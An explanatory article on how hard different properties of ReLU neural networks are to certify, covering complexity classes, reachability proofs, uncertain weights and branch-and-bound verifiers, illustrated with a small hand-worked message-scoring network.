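# How Expensive Different Safety Properties of Neural Networks Are to Certify

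## What it means to certify a property of a neural network

Certifying a property of a neural network means proving that the property holds for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Such a proof is called a certificate. Researchers took the idea from the study of ordinary software. Albarghouthi recounts in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) that Alan Turing proved a small program correct in 1949. The usual reason to certify a network is that a rare error could kill someone, as in avionics, vehicle control, and medical diagnosis.

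The computing time needed to certify a property depends on the property as well as on the size of the network. For a network that scores messages for danger, one might want to certify that no message gets a score above 2, or that no phrase makes every message containing it look safe. Theorists place the second problem in a class that they believe to be strictly harder, although the two claims sound about equally modest in English.

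### The network

In a feedforward network, numbers pass through a sequence of layers and never loop back. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by fixed weights, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. A very common activation is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, uses the convention that every unit after the inputs applies its activation, the output units included. Unit i then computes

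yᵢ = max(0, Σⱼ cⱼᵢ xⱼ + bᵢ),

where the xⱼ are the outputs of the layer before, the cⱼᵢ are the weights and bᵢ is the bias. Training sets the weights and biases; certification usually starts afterwards and treats them as constants.

The message scorer can be small enough to work through by hand. Give it three inputs, each between 0 and 1: t for the strength of threatening language, w for the strength of references to weapons, and s for a number that encodes the sender's name. It has three hidden units and one output:

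- h₁ = max(0, t + w − 1)
- h₂ = max(0, t − w)
- h₃ = max(0, s − 1)
- score = max(0, 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃)

A score of 1 or more gives the verdict "dangerous", and anything lower gives "safe".

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Here the lines t + w = 1 and t = w cut the square of possible values of t and w into four regions, and the score is given by a single linear formula inside each one. For instance, the score is 3t + w − 2 where h₁ and h₂ are both on. Each further unit can double the number of on-off patterns, so fifty units allow up to 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Certification is difficult mostly because there can be so many patterns.

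### Specifications, counterexamples and certificates

A specification states a property formally by defining the allowed inputs and what must be true of the outputs. Albarghouthi gives an example from an aircraft collision-avoidance network, which scores each possible manoeuvre and picks the one with the lowest score. The allowed inputs are those in which the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while the network's own aircraft flies fast. For all these inputs, the score for doing nothing must be below 1,500.

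Nobody can fully specify such a network's job. Albarghouthi points out that there is no mathematical definition of correctly recognising a cat, and there is none for recognising a dangerous message either. A certificate for the message scorer could therefore establish only some narrower fact about how its score behaves, not that it recognises danger. Albarghouthi is among the researchers who think that finding the right specification is harder than proving that a network meets it.

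A counterexample is an allowed input, or pair of inputs, on which the property fails. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim. For example, the claim that the score never exceeds 1.5 is false because t = w = 1 gives a score of 2.

Passing tests, however, cannot prove that a property holds. For example, a message with t = 0.8 and w = 0.9 scores 1.4. If rewording can shift each value by up to 0.05, a tester might try a thousand variants and get the verdict "dangerous" every time, but infinitely many would remain untested. A certificate covers them all by bounding the score. Within the allowed changes, t is at least 0.75 and w is at least 0.85, so h₁ is at least 0.6. The other hidden units never contribute a negative amount, so the score is at least 1.2.

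Searching hard for failures and finding none does not prove that there are none either. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes SoundnessBench, a set of problems built by the developers of α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. Some of its specifications have counterexamples that the developers planted so that standard attacks, such as following the network's gradient towards a failure, would have trouble finding them. An engineer who relied on those attacks could easily conclude that the false specifications were true.

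### Five properties of the message scorer

The five kinds of property whose costs differ, stated for the message scorer, are these:

- Output bound: the score stays within a stated range for every allowed message.
- Local robustness: the verdict on a given message stays the same under every small change to that message.
- Insensitivity to chosen inputs: changing the sender's name, and nothing else, never changes the score.
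- Monotonicity: more evidence of danger, with everything else equal, never lowers the score.
- Absence of triggers: no fixed phrase makes the verdict "safe" whatever the rest of the message contains.

The rewording example above is a case of local robustness. The toy network satisfies the output bound, with scores between 0 and 2, and its output does not depend on the sender's name. The weight on s is not zero, but h₃ stays off as long as s is at most 1. This last property would fail if the specification allowed s = 2, so the set of allowed inputs is part of the claim, along with the requirement on the output.

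Monotonicity fails because, with t fixed at 0.5, raising w from 0 to 0.5 lowers the score from 0.5 to 0, so a half-threatening message is rated less dangerous once it mentions weapons. The counterexample is a pair of messages because monotonicity, like insensitivity, is a relational property, meaning that it compares the network's outputs on two inputs. VNN-LIB, the format researchers use to exchange specifications, could not express several runs of the same network until a new version came out in 2026, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

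Whether the toy network has a trigger depends on which inputs the fixed pattern may overwrite. The pattern here is a value written over one input, much as it would be a phrase in a network that reads words. If an attacker controls w, no trigger exists, because a message with t = 1 scores 1 + v and gets the verdict "dangerous" whatever value v the attacker chooses. If the attacker controls t instead, t = 0 is a trigger, because it switches off both h₁ and h₂ and leaves a score of 0 for every w and every allowed s.

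### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a stated property of a given network or to find a counterexample. For a network f, a set X of allowed inputs and a requirement ψ on the output, the property is "for all x in X, ψ(f(x))". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that, in practice, verifiers look for an x in X that violates ψ. Showing that no such x exists proves the property.

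A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

A useful verifier can be sound but incomplete, as the toy network shows. Suppose a verifier computes the range of each hidden unit separately. It finds that h₁ and h₂ are each at most 1 and that h₃ is 0, so it concludes that the score is at most 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This bound is correct and proves any claim with a limit of 3 or more. A limit of 2.5 also holds, but this verifier cannot prove it, because computing the ranges separately ignores the fact that h₁ and h₂ never reach 1 on the same message. *FAME* (2026) calls this outcome a "don't know" state. A complete verifier could find the true maximum of 2 by examining the four regions one at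 a time, but this would take more work.

The yearly competition for verifiers penalizes unsoundness heavily. Under the 2026 rules that Ladner and colleagues describe, a correct proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points, enough to cancel 15 correct ones.

A sound verifier proves facts about a mathematical object that differs slightly from the program that runs on a chip. Most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Albarghouthi notes that verifiers can model machine arithmetic bit by bit, but this usually takes more computation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits the difference between full-precision models and their deployed versions to mislead every sound verifier its authors knew of. Rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. The 2026 competition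 accepted a counterexample as a refutation only if its input, and the output that a fixed reference program computed from it, met the conditions exactly. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample against a tool that had proved the property.

### Complexity classes in plain words

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the necessary work grows with the size of the input, n. For certification, n is mainly the number of units and weights in the network. Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than nᵏ for some fixed k. Doubling n multiplies the work by eight if it grows like n³, whereas adding one to n is enough to double work that grows like 2ⁿ.

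Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) uses the example of searching for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone can check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows how to find one significantly faster than by trying every group. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, in that a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all.

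| Class | Which problems it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program can find the answer in polynomial time | Does this one message get the verdict "safe"? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time | Are there k users in this social network who are all friends? |
| co-NP | Every "no" has a short counterexample that a program can check in polynomial time | Is this social network free of groups of k mutual friends? |
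| Σ₂ᴾ | "Is there an A such that every B ...?", for short A and B and a condition that is quick to check | Is there a phrase such that every message containing it gets the verdict "safe"? |
| Π₂ᴾ | "For every A, is there a B ...?", with the same limits | Does every phrase appear in some message with the verdict "dangerous"? |
| PSPACE | A polynomial amount of memory is enough, however long the program runs | Can the first player force a win from this position in Hex, on a board of any size? |
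| NEXPTIME | Every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in exponential time; the proof itself may be exponentially long | Can these kinds of tile fill a grid of 2ⁿ by 2ⁿ cells with all edges matching? |
| Undecidable | No program gives the right answer in every case | Will this computer program ever stop? |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it. A co-NP-complete problem is therefore one of the hardest problems in co-NP. This meaning of "complete" is unrelated to its meaning in "complete verifier".

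Each class from P down to NEXPTIME is contained in every class below it in the table, except that NP and co-NP are not known to contain one another, and neither are Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ. Mathematicians have proved that NEXPTIME contains problems outside P, but not that P differs from NP. If P and NP were equal, co-NP, Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ would equal P too. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report that most computer scientists expect P and NP to differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts his own confidence at 96%.

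### Growth in the worst case and time on a given network

"Hard" in these results does not mean "needs exponential time". Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had assumed until October 2026. The hypothesis states that 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. The paper gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential, but it does not show that 3-SAT is in P.

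OpenAI announced a similar algorithm in the same week, and it shows how poorly growth can predict running time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version with the best guarantee tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm made no practical formula easier to solve, although it changed what theorists know about growth.

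A problem can also be easier in practice than its complexity class implies, because the class describes the worst case. Wurm observes that even a Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem may have easy instances. Similarly, verifiers can translate ReLU networks into linear formulas, and although deciding whether such a formula has a solution is NP-complete, Albarghouthi notes that existing solvers handle large ones efficiently.

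Describing how hard a property is to certify therefore requires both its complexity class and the time a verifier needs on an actual network. The competition provides measurements of that time. Each problem consists of one network, one specification and one time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. The time limits for a set of related problems can total at most six hours, enough for, say, a hundred problems of 3.6 minutes each.

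## How the form of a claim sets its worst-case cost

Most claims about a network are built from the phrases "for every" and "there is", which logicians call quantifiers. "No message gets a score above 2" needs one quantifier, because it means that for every message, the score is at most 2. "Some phrase makes every message look safe" needs two, because it means that there is a phrase such that, for every message containing it, the verdict is "safe". Wurm shows that for ReLU networks, the sequence of quantifiers limits how hard a claim can be to decide if the unknowns are inputs, but not if they include the network's own weights.

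### A network as a formula

The first step of the argument is to rewrite the network in a restricted language called real addition. Formulas in this language can add real-valued variables, multiply them by fixed rational numbers, compare the results, and join comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". They cannot multiply one variable by another.

A ReLU unit fits into this language because it has only two modes, both linear. The first hidden unit of the message scorer, h₁ = max(0, t + w − 1), becomes

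Either t + w − 1 ≤ 0 and h₁ = 0, or t + w − 1 ≥ 0 and h₁ = t + w − 1.

The other two hidden units and the score have lines of the same kind. Joining the four lines with "and" produces a formula, G, that is true exactly when h₁, h₂, h₃ and the score have the values the network computes from t, w and s.

Doubling the number of units and weights in a network only about doubles the length of G, although the number of possible on-off patterns can grow from 2ⁿ to 2²ⁿ. The "or" in each line lets G cover all these patterns without listing each one. The same translation works for any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces, but not for smooth curves such as the sigmoid.

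### From the formula to the complexity class

Real addition has no expression for "the score of this message", so a claim about the score needs variables for the outputs of the units as well as for the inputs. The claim that the score never exceeds 2 becomes:

for every t, w, s, h₁, h₂, h₃ and score: if t, w and s lie between 0 and 1 and G is true, then score ≤ 2.

One could also say that for every t, w and s *there are* values of the other variables that make G true and keep the score at 2 or less. This version adds an alternation, a switch from "for every" to "there is", which makes the claim look harder than it is. The two versions are equivalent because the input determines the output of every unit, so Wurm can always put the units' variables under a quantifier already in the claim.

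Comparing two messages adds no alternation either. To state that more evidence of weapons never lowers the score, one writes G twice with separate variables, requires that the messages agree on t and s and that the second has the larger w, and concludes that the second score is at least as high as the first. All the variables still stand under one "for every". A trigger does need an alternation. If the attacker controls t, the claim that a trigger exists reads:

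there is a v such that, for every w, s, h₁, h₂, h₃ and score: if w and s are allowed and G is true with v in place of t, then score < 1.

Eduardo Sontag proved in *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985) that deciding sentences of real addition with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy. It is complete for the level's Σ class if the first block is "there is", and for its Π class if the first block is "for every". The first level consists of NP (Σ) and co-NP (Π), the second of Σ₂ᴾ and Π₂ᴾ, and each later level allows one more alternation. Deciding whether an output bound holds is therefore in co-NP, and deciding whether a trigger exists is in Σ₂ᴾ.

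It is not obvious that real numbers fit this scheme, because the definitions of these classes require short objects and a real number can have infinitely many digits. *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition* (Ferrante and Rackoff, 1975) partly resolves this difficulty by proving that a sentence of real addition keeps its truth value if each quantifier ranges only over a suitable finite set of rational numbers. The paper's procedure for arbitrary sentences can still use memory exponential in the sentence's length. Sontag's later result is sharper for sentences with a fixed number of alternations, which covers the properties that people usually want to certify.

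The quantifiers in a claim give only an upper limit on how hard it is to certify, and a property may be easier than that. For example, if a network's units pass on their weighted sums unchanged, checking a bound on its output is in P, even though the claim has the same "for every" form. Showing that a property reaches the limit takes a separate proof, usually a translation of a known hard problem into networks.

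Some properties still lack a proof of hardness. One example is the claim that a network is robust nowhere, meaning that for every input, some small change alters the network's classification. The form of this claim places it in Π₂ᴾ, but whether it is among the hardest problems in that class is an open question. Wurm nevertheless concludes that certifying it is harder than certifying robustness around one input. This may be right, but the form of the claim does not establish it.

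### What counts as evidence

The levels also differ in what someone must show to settle a dispute. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) describes a short counterexample for a false "for every" claim. It gives the on-off state of every unit and the output condition that fails. What remains is a linear program, a system of linear conditions that a computer can check for a solution in polynomial time.

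Take the false claim that the score never exceeds 1.5, and suppose someone reports that it fails with h₁ on, h₂ and h₃ off, and the output unit on. The conditions to check are

t + w − 1 ≥ 0, t − w ≤ 0, s − 1 ≤ 0 and 2(t + w − 1) > 1.5,

with all three inputs between 0 and 1. One solution is t = w = 0.9 and s = 0, which gives a score of 1.6. The theoretical argument uses the on-off pattern instead of the message itself because the pattern is certain to be short, at one bit per unit, whereas an arbitrary violating input might have a very long decimal expansion.

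Proving a true claim by the same method means showing that the linear program has no solution for any possible pattern. Verifiers can do better by ruling out many patterns at once. However, if every true claim of this kind had a short proof, NP and co-NP would be equal, which most theorists doubt. The length of the certificate can therefore be an obstacle even when finding it is easy.

A correct report of a trigger is also hard to check. Suppose a tester reports that a certain phrase makes the network classify every message as safe. One message that contains the phrase and is still classified as dangerous refutes the report. Confirming the report requires certifying the network with the phrase held fixed, which is itself a co-NP problem. This is easy for the toy network's trigger, t = 0, but in a large network this step alone could be too hard for a verifier.

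Proving that no trigger exists requires even more, because the proof must give, for every possible phrase, a message on which that phrase fails. Each message is quick to check, but there may be exponentially many phrases.

### Uncertain weights

The claims so far treat the weights as constants, but the weights a network runs with can differ from the intended ones. Radiation can corrupt memory, an attacker can flip stored bits, and analog chips, which represent weights as physical quantities, reproduce them only approximately. Certification must then show that the output meets the requirement for every allowed input and every set of weights within given tolerances.

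This claim has no alternation, but that isn't enough to show it is in co-NP, because the translation into real addition fails. A unit multiplies its weights by the outputs of the previous layer, and now both are unknown. In the message scorer, let a be the weight on t in h₁ and b the weight on h₁ in the score. Where h₁ is on, the score contains the term b·a·t, a product of three unknowns. Each further layer can add another factor, so the network becomes a polynomial in the unknowns instead of a linear formula.

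The right class for such problems is ∃ℝ (the existential theory of the reals). It contains every problem that a program can efficiently translate into the question of whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. ∀ℝ contains the same problems with "yes" and "no" exchanged, so it suits claims that no bad combination exists. ∃ℝ contains NP, ∀ℝ contains co-NP, and PSPACE contains all four. Theorists generally expect ∃ℝ to be larger than NP, but this is unproved.

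Short counterexamples are no longer certain to exist. The equations x₁ = 2, x₂ = x₁², x₃ = x₂² and so on take only a few symbols each, but x₄₀ has more than 500 billion binary digits. A set of weights that breaks a small network could likewise have too many digits to write out.

Wurm proves that deciding safety under such weight changes is ∀ℝ-complete for ReLU networks. The proof starts from systems of equations that contain only conditions of the forms a + b = c and a·b = 1, with each unknown confined to a prescribed interval between ½ and 2. Other researchers had already shown that deciding whether such a system has a solution is ∃ℝ-complete. A network can represent the system as follows:

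1. The network has one input, fixed at 1. A connection from it with an uncertain weight a produces a unit whose output is a.
2. The sum a + b = c is a linear condition on the outputs of three such units.
3. For the product a·b = 1, the network uses another uncertain weight, q, in two places. One copy acts on the fixed input and yields q. The other acts on the unit with output a and yields q·a. Requiring q = b and q·a = 1 then forces a·b = 1.

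Weights that satisfy all the conditions exist exactly when the equations have a solution. None of these units has to switch on or off, so the difficulty comes entirely from multiplying unknowns. If the weights were known, every question about this network would be a linear program. Wurm obtains the safety claim by adding ReLU units that sum the sizes of all the errors in the equations, and asking whether this sum stays above zero for every permitted set of weights.

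The problem stays in the same complexity class when the tolerances are tighter. For a network with P uncertain weights, it remains ∀ℝ-complete even when every tolerance is at most 1/Pᶜ, for any fixed c. With c = 2 and a million uncertain weights, each tolerance would be at most one trillionth.

By comparison, a non-linear condition outside the network doesn't always make a claim harder to decide. One privacy claim in the same paper is that any two inputs whose outputs fall in a given region lie within a certain distance of each other. Deciding this claim is only co-NP-complete, even though straight-line distance involves squares. The squares appear only once, at the end, and aren't multiplied together layer after layer. Once the on-off patterns are known, the possible pairs of inputs form a shape with flat sides, and if their distance has a maximum, it occurs at a corner. Corners have short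 descriptions, so a false claim still has a short counterexample.

### Certificates after fine-tuning and hardware faults

Fine-tuning, or training a finished network further on new data, produces another network with known weights. Certifying it is a problem of the same class as before, but the old certificate does not cover the new weights. In the message scorer, raising the weight on s from 1 to 1.01 turns h₃ into max(0, 1.01s − 1), which is positive for s above about 0.99. The property that held exactly before is now false, because the sender's name can change the score by up to 0.01.

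A developer can therefore certify each new version separately, or try to certify in advance every version within some distance of the original. The ∀ℝ result applies to the second approach if the weights can vary continuously and independently within their tolerances, but it does not rule out certifying a particular network this way. If every weight in the toy network may be off by 1%, then h₁ is at most 1.02, h₂ at most 1.01 and h₃ at most 0.01. The score is at most 2.02 × 1.02 + 1.01 × 1.01 + 1.01 × 0.01, or about 3.09. This calculation is sound but incomplete, and certifies a limit of 3.1 for all these networks at once.

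Analog chips match the theorem best, because all their weights are slightly off at the same time. In digital memory, a stored weight can take only finitely many values. A counterexample can then list the faulty weights and the on-off states of the units, and a linear program can check the rest, so safety under such faults is back in co-NP. Certifying it can still take a lot of computation. A network with a million 8-bit weights has 8 million possible single-bit faults, and a verifier that handled them one at a time would have to solve 8 million separate problems.

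Wurm finds a similar difference for repair, the search for a small change to the weights that makes a failed property hold. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂ᴾ. If they can be continuous, the best known upper bound is the level above ∃ℝ in a hierarchy built on real numbers. Repair tools often solve the continuous problem and round the result to answer the finite-grid one.

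Many complete verifiers translate a network into a mixed-integer linear program, in which yes-or-no variables record whether each unit is on and all other conditions are linear. Treating the weights as unknowns too breaks this linearity, and the theorem implies that no translation of reasonable size can restore it in general unless ∃ℝ equals NP. The remaining methods, such as splitting the range of each weight into smaller intervals, can prove many bounds but are not guaranteed to finish with an answer. Engineers mostly protect weights in other ways, such as redundant copies and error-correcting memory, which are meant to keep the weights constant so that the original certificate still applies.

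The proof requires weights that the network uses in more than one place, as when a convolutional network applies the same small filter across an image. Nobody knows whether safety is as hard to decide under two simpler fault models, one where each weight is used once and has its own tolerance, and one where only a single weight is uncertain.

### Does random noise remove the hard cases?

Hardness proofs build artificial networks with carefully chosen weights that training is unlikely to produce exactly. The difficulty might depend on exact relationships among those weights, in which case a little random noise would remove it. This happens with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which is very slow on certain contrived inputs but fast on average after small random changes to them. The study of such averages is called smoothed analysis.

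In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) shows that small random changes to a network's parameters do not make verification easy in general. An adversary first chooses a network, and independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) is then added to every weight and bias before the verifier starts. If some sound and complete verifier had an expected running time polynomial in the size of the problem for every network the adversary might choose, then NP would be contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomised program can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most theorists consider this about as unlikely as P = NP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer and at most three inputs to each hidden unit.

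The proof works because the highest outputs of the hard networks are far enough from the threshold that noise rarely changes the answer. It starts from the known result that it is NP-hard to distinguish logical formulas whose m clauses can all be true together from those in which at most 90% can. Soltanalian turns each formula into a network whose highest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second. With the threshold halfway between, the noise would have to move the output by at least m/60, or about 0.0167m, to change the answer. The total noise moves it by less than 0.01m on average. For 64 clauses, the chance that the answer changes is below 0.04%, and it shrinks exponentially as m grows. A verifier that was fast on the noisy networks would therefore solve the original NP-hard problem.

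This argument fails without a margin that grows with the network. Soltanalian also tested networks of up to 128 similar blocks in which only one block decided the answer. The noise level at which his bound still protected the answer in half of the random draws fell from about 0.00115 for one block to 0.0000085 for 128. When every block contributed to the margin, the level hardly changed. Noise may therefore still help with hard networks that depend on a single small defect, although this experiment did not measure how long verifiers took on them.

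The theorem also establishes nothing about trained networks, since an adversary chooses the starting point. Soltanalian lists conditions under which fast exact verification remains possible, including few inputs, special architectures, and margins that training creates. Another is a limit on the number of unstable units, which are on for some allowed inputs and off for others. If only ten units are unstable, verification takes at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear programs, however many other units the network has.

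### What worst-case results mean for a given network

A hardness result does not predict that a verifier will fail on a particular network, since programs solve NP-hard problems every day. Lance Fortnow, writing on the Computational Complexity blog, accepts that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers work well on the problems people care about. It is also possible that P = NP but the algorithm is too slow for anyone to use.

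If P ≠ NP, no sound and complete verifier for output bounds can run in polynomial time on all ReLU networks. A developer who needs a certificate by a certain date therefore cannot rely on completeness alone, and must also know that the network has some favourable property, such as few unstable units. A verifier's good performance on ordinary networks also offers little protection when someone benefits from making verification fail, as the supplier of a tampered network might.

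The condition "if P ≠ NP" is still an assumption. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that theorists had long regarded as an easier problem to solve first. Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP by only one percentage point in response. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier did more damage because, as Szeider notes, it removed the premise of every lower bound that depends on the hypothesis. The results of Wurm and Soltanalian do not depend on that hypothesis. Even P = NP is not known to imply that ∀ℝ = P.

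Two problems in the same complexity class can take very different amounts of time to solve, because polynomial differences in size do not affect the class. A claim about pairs of inputs, for example, needs two copies of the network. This doubling is negligible in complexity theory, but with fifty units it raises the largest possible number of on-off patterns from 2⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰. Wurm writes that checking monotonicity "costs exactly what robustness certification costs", which is true of the complexity class but not of computing time.

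The set of allowed inputs can matter even more. In the rewording example, the small changes always leave h₁ on and both h₂ and h₃ off, so one linear program is enough. Over all allowed messages, h₁ and h₂ are both unstable, so there are four patterns to examine. For pairs of messages there are up to sixteen, although all three checks are co-NP problems on the same network.

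## Bounds on what a network can output

An output bound is the claim that every input in a set A gives an output in a set B. For the message scorer, A could be all messages with t, w and s between 0 and 1, and B all scores from 0 to 2. An engineer who needs only a fixed range like this can guarantee it by clipping the score in the last step, but many useful bounds apply only to some inputs. For example, in *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that a collision-avoidance network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course.

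The limit can also depend on the input. One set of problems in the 2026 competition, LinearizeNN, concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The steering command must stay within a margin of a linear function of the aircraft's position and heading. The benchmark adds layers that carry the inputs to the end of the network and combine them with the command, which turns the requirement into an ordinary output bound.

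### Reachability

Theorists usually study the opposite problem, reachability, which is to decide whether some input in A gives an output in a stated set of bad outputs. The bound holds exactly when no such input exists. Reachability is NP-complete, so deciding whether an output bound holds is co-NP-complete. This is why some papers call the problem NP-complete and others call it co-NP-complete.

The standard definition of reachability describes the bad outputs by linear inequalities that must all hold at once. Scores outside the range from 0 to 2 don't fit this definition, because they are either below 0 or above 2. A verifier therefore checks separately whether the network can reach a score below 0 and whether it can reach one above 2. The bound holds if the network can reach neither.

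Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, but their proof had two gaps. Sälzer and Lange, who saw no reason to doubt the result, repaired both gaps in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and extended the work in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

One gap was in the argument that reachability belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a violating input and running the network on it. This works only if the input has a reasonable number of digits, which they didn't show. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the on-off pattern, the short counterexample described earlier, which leaves only a linear program to solve. By a standard theorem, a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution with few digits. So if any violating input exists, a short one does too, and the original argument is valid.

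The other gap was in the proof of hardness, which translates logical formulas into networks. Logical variables are true or false, but a network's inputs can take any value in between, so the translation must rule out intermediate values. Katz and colleagues used a small piece of network, or gadget, that computes

z = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1),

and required z to lie between 0 and ε, a small constant. They believed that only values of x near 0 or 1 would pass. With ε = 0.1, however, x = 0.5 gives z = 0 and passes, as does every other x from 0 to 1. Sälzer and Lange replaced the gadget with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which is the distance of x from ½. Between 0 and 1, it reaches ½ only at the two ends. Katz and colleagues later repaired this gap in a different way, but left the other one open.

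### How ReLU units encode logical clauses

Take the formula "(p or q) and (not p or q)", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each part in brackets is a clause, and a single ReLU unit can detect whether it fails:

- ReLU(1 − p − q) is 1 if p and q are both 0, which breaks the first clause. For the other three combinations it is 0.
- ReLU(p − q) is 1 if p is 1 and q is 0, which breaks the second clause. Otherwise it is 0.

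The network adds up the distances of the variables from ½ and subtracts the clause units:

y = |p − ½| + |q − ½| − ReLU(1 − p − q) − ReLU(p − q).

Each distance takes two ReLU units. The two distances add up to at most 1, and the clause units can only lower the total, so the output reaches 1 exactly when each input is 0 or 1 and no clause fails. Setting p = 0 and q = 1 gives an output of y = 1, so the formula can be true.

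Adding a third clause, "not q", contributes −ReLU(q) to the output. No choice of p and q satisfies all three clauses, and the highest output drops to 0. Proving that the output never exceeds ½ therefore proves that the formula is contradictory. The same construction turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a network with 2n + m hidden units, so a fast method for bounding outputs would also solve every problem in NP quickly.

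This network has only one hidden layer and one output. Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem stays hard even if every weight and bias must take one of three values: zero, one fixed positive number and one fixed negative number. Simplifying a network's structure or coarsely rounding its weights therefore doesn't make the problem easy in the worst case.

Shrinking the set of allowed inputs does not help either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verifying output bounds is co-NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if the allowed inputs form a tiny ball. Their networks compute weighted sums of the differences |xᵢ − xⱼ|, with some negative weights, and the question is whether the sum is ever positive. Halving every input halves the output, so if the sum is positive anywhere,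 it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Checking a small ball around the origin is therefore as hard as checking all inputs. Biases can shift the network so that the same holds for a ball centered elsewhere.

Current verifiers can still solve clause networks of moderate size. The 2026 competition included 100 of them, built from random formulas with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. The largest network had about 700 hidden units. Half of the formulas were satisfiable, and the designer knew which. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools answered all 100 correctly with a limit of about 100 seconds each. Formulas of this size are also small for modern logic solvers, so the result is consistent with solving time that grows exponentially at larger sizes.

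### Intervals, slopes and cases

The cheapest way to bound an output is to compute the range of each unit from the ranges in the layer before. This takes about as much work as running the network twice but, as with the message scorer, it loses track of how units depend on one another. The function

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x from −1 to 1,

is always 0. Each ReLU on its own ranges from 0 to 1, however, so interval arithmetic concludes only that y lies between −1 and 1. Anyone can see that the two terms cancel. Trained networks contain many units that nearly cancel in the same way, and their bounds suffer for the same reason.

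Linear bounds keep part of the dependence. Instead of a range, the verifier stores two straight lines in x, one below the unit's output and one above it. For a unit whose input runs from −1 to 1, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve. The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1:

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2.

To bound y from above, the verifier uses the upper line for the first term and the lower line for the second:

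y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx = ½ + (½ − α)x.

With α = ½, the x disappears and the bound is ½. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound is 1, no better than the interval bound. Because the slope affects the bound this much, α,β-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, improving them step by step as in training. Interval and linear bounds are both forms of bound propagation, which carries bounds through the network layer by layer.

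No slope brings the bound below ½, because a straight line can't follow the bend in the ReLU curve. Splitting the problem into two cases at the bend removes the error. If x ≥ 0, both terms equal x, so y = x − x = 0. If x ≤ 0, both terms are 0, so y = 0. Together, the cases prove that y is never above 0.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier computes a bound, and if it is too loose, picks an unstable unit and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. It stops splitting a case once the bound proves the claim there, and stops altogether if it finds a counterexample. Stable units never need a split, because they are linear over the whole set of allowed inputs.

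With k unstable units there can be 2ᵏ cases, since each new split can double the number. How many of them a verifier needs depends on how tight the claim is. Take ten copies of the function above, each with its own input, and add them up. The true output is 0, and linear bounds give 10 × ½ = 5. Splitting on the sign of one input removes ½ from the bound. The cost of a proof is then as follows:

- The claim y ≤ 5 needs no splits.
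- The claim y ≤ 2 needs six splits along every branch, or 2⁶ = 64 cases.
- The claim y ≤ 0 needs all ten, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases.

The inputs don't interact here, so a program that detected this could treat the ten copies separately and check only 20 cases. In a trained network, most units depend on most inputs, so this shortcut is rarely available.

One split often fixes several units. In the original example, knowing the sign of x fixes both ReLUs, so there are two cases instead of four. In a deep network, fixing a unit also narrows the ranges in later layers, which can make more units stable. Verifiers depend on this because there can be too many patterns to check one by one. The collision-avoidance networks, for example, have 300 ReLU units and up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

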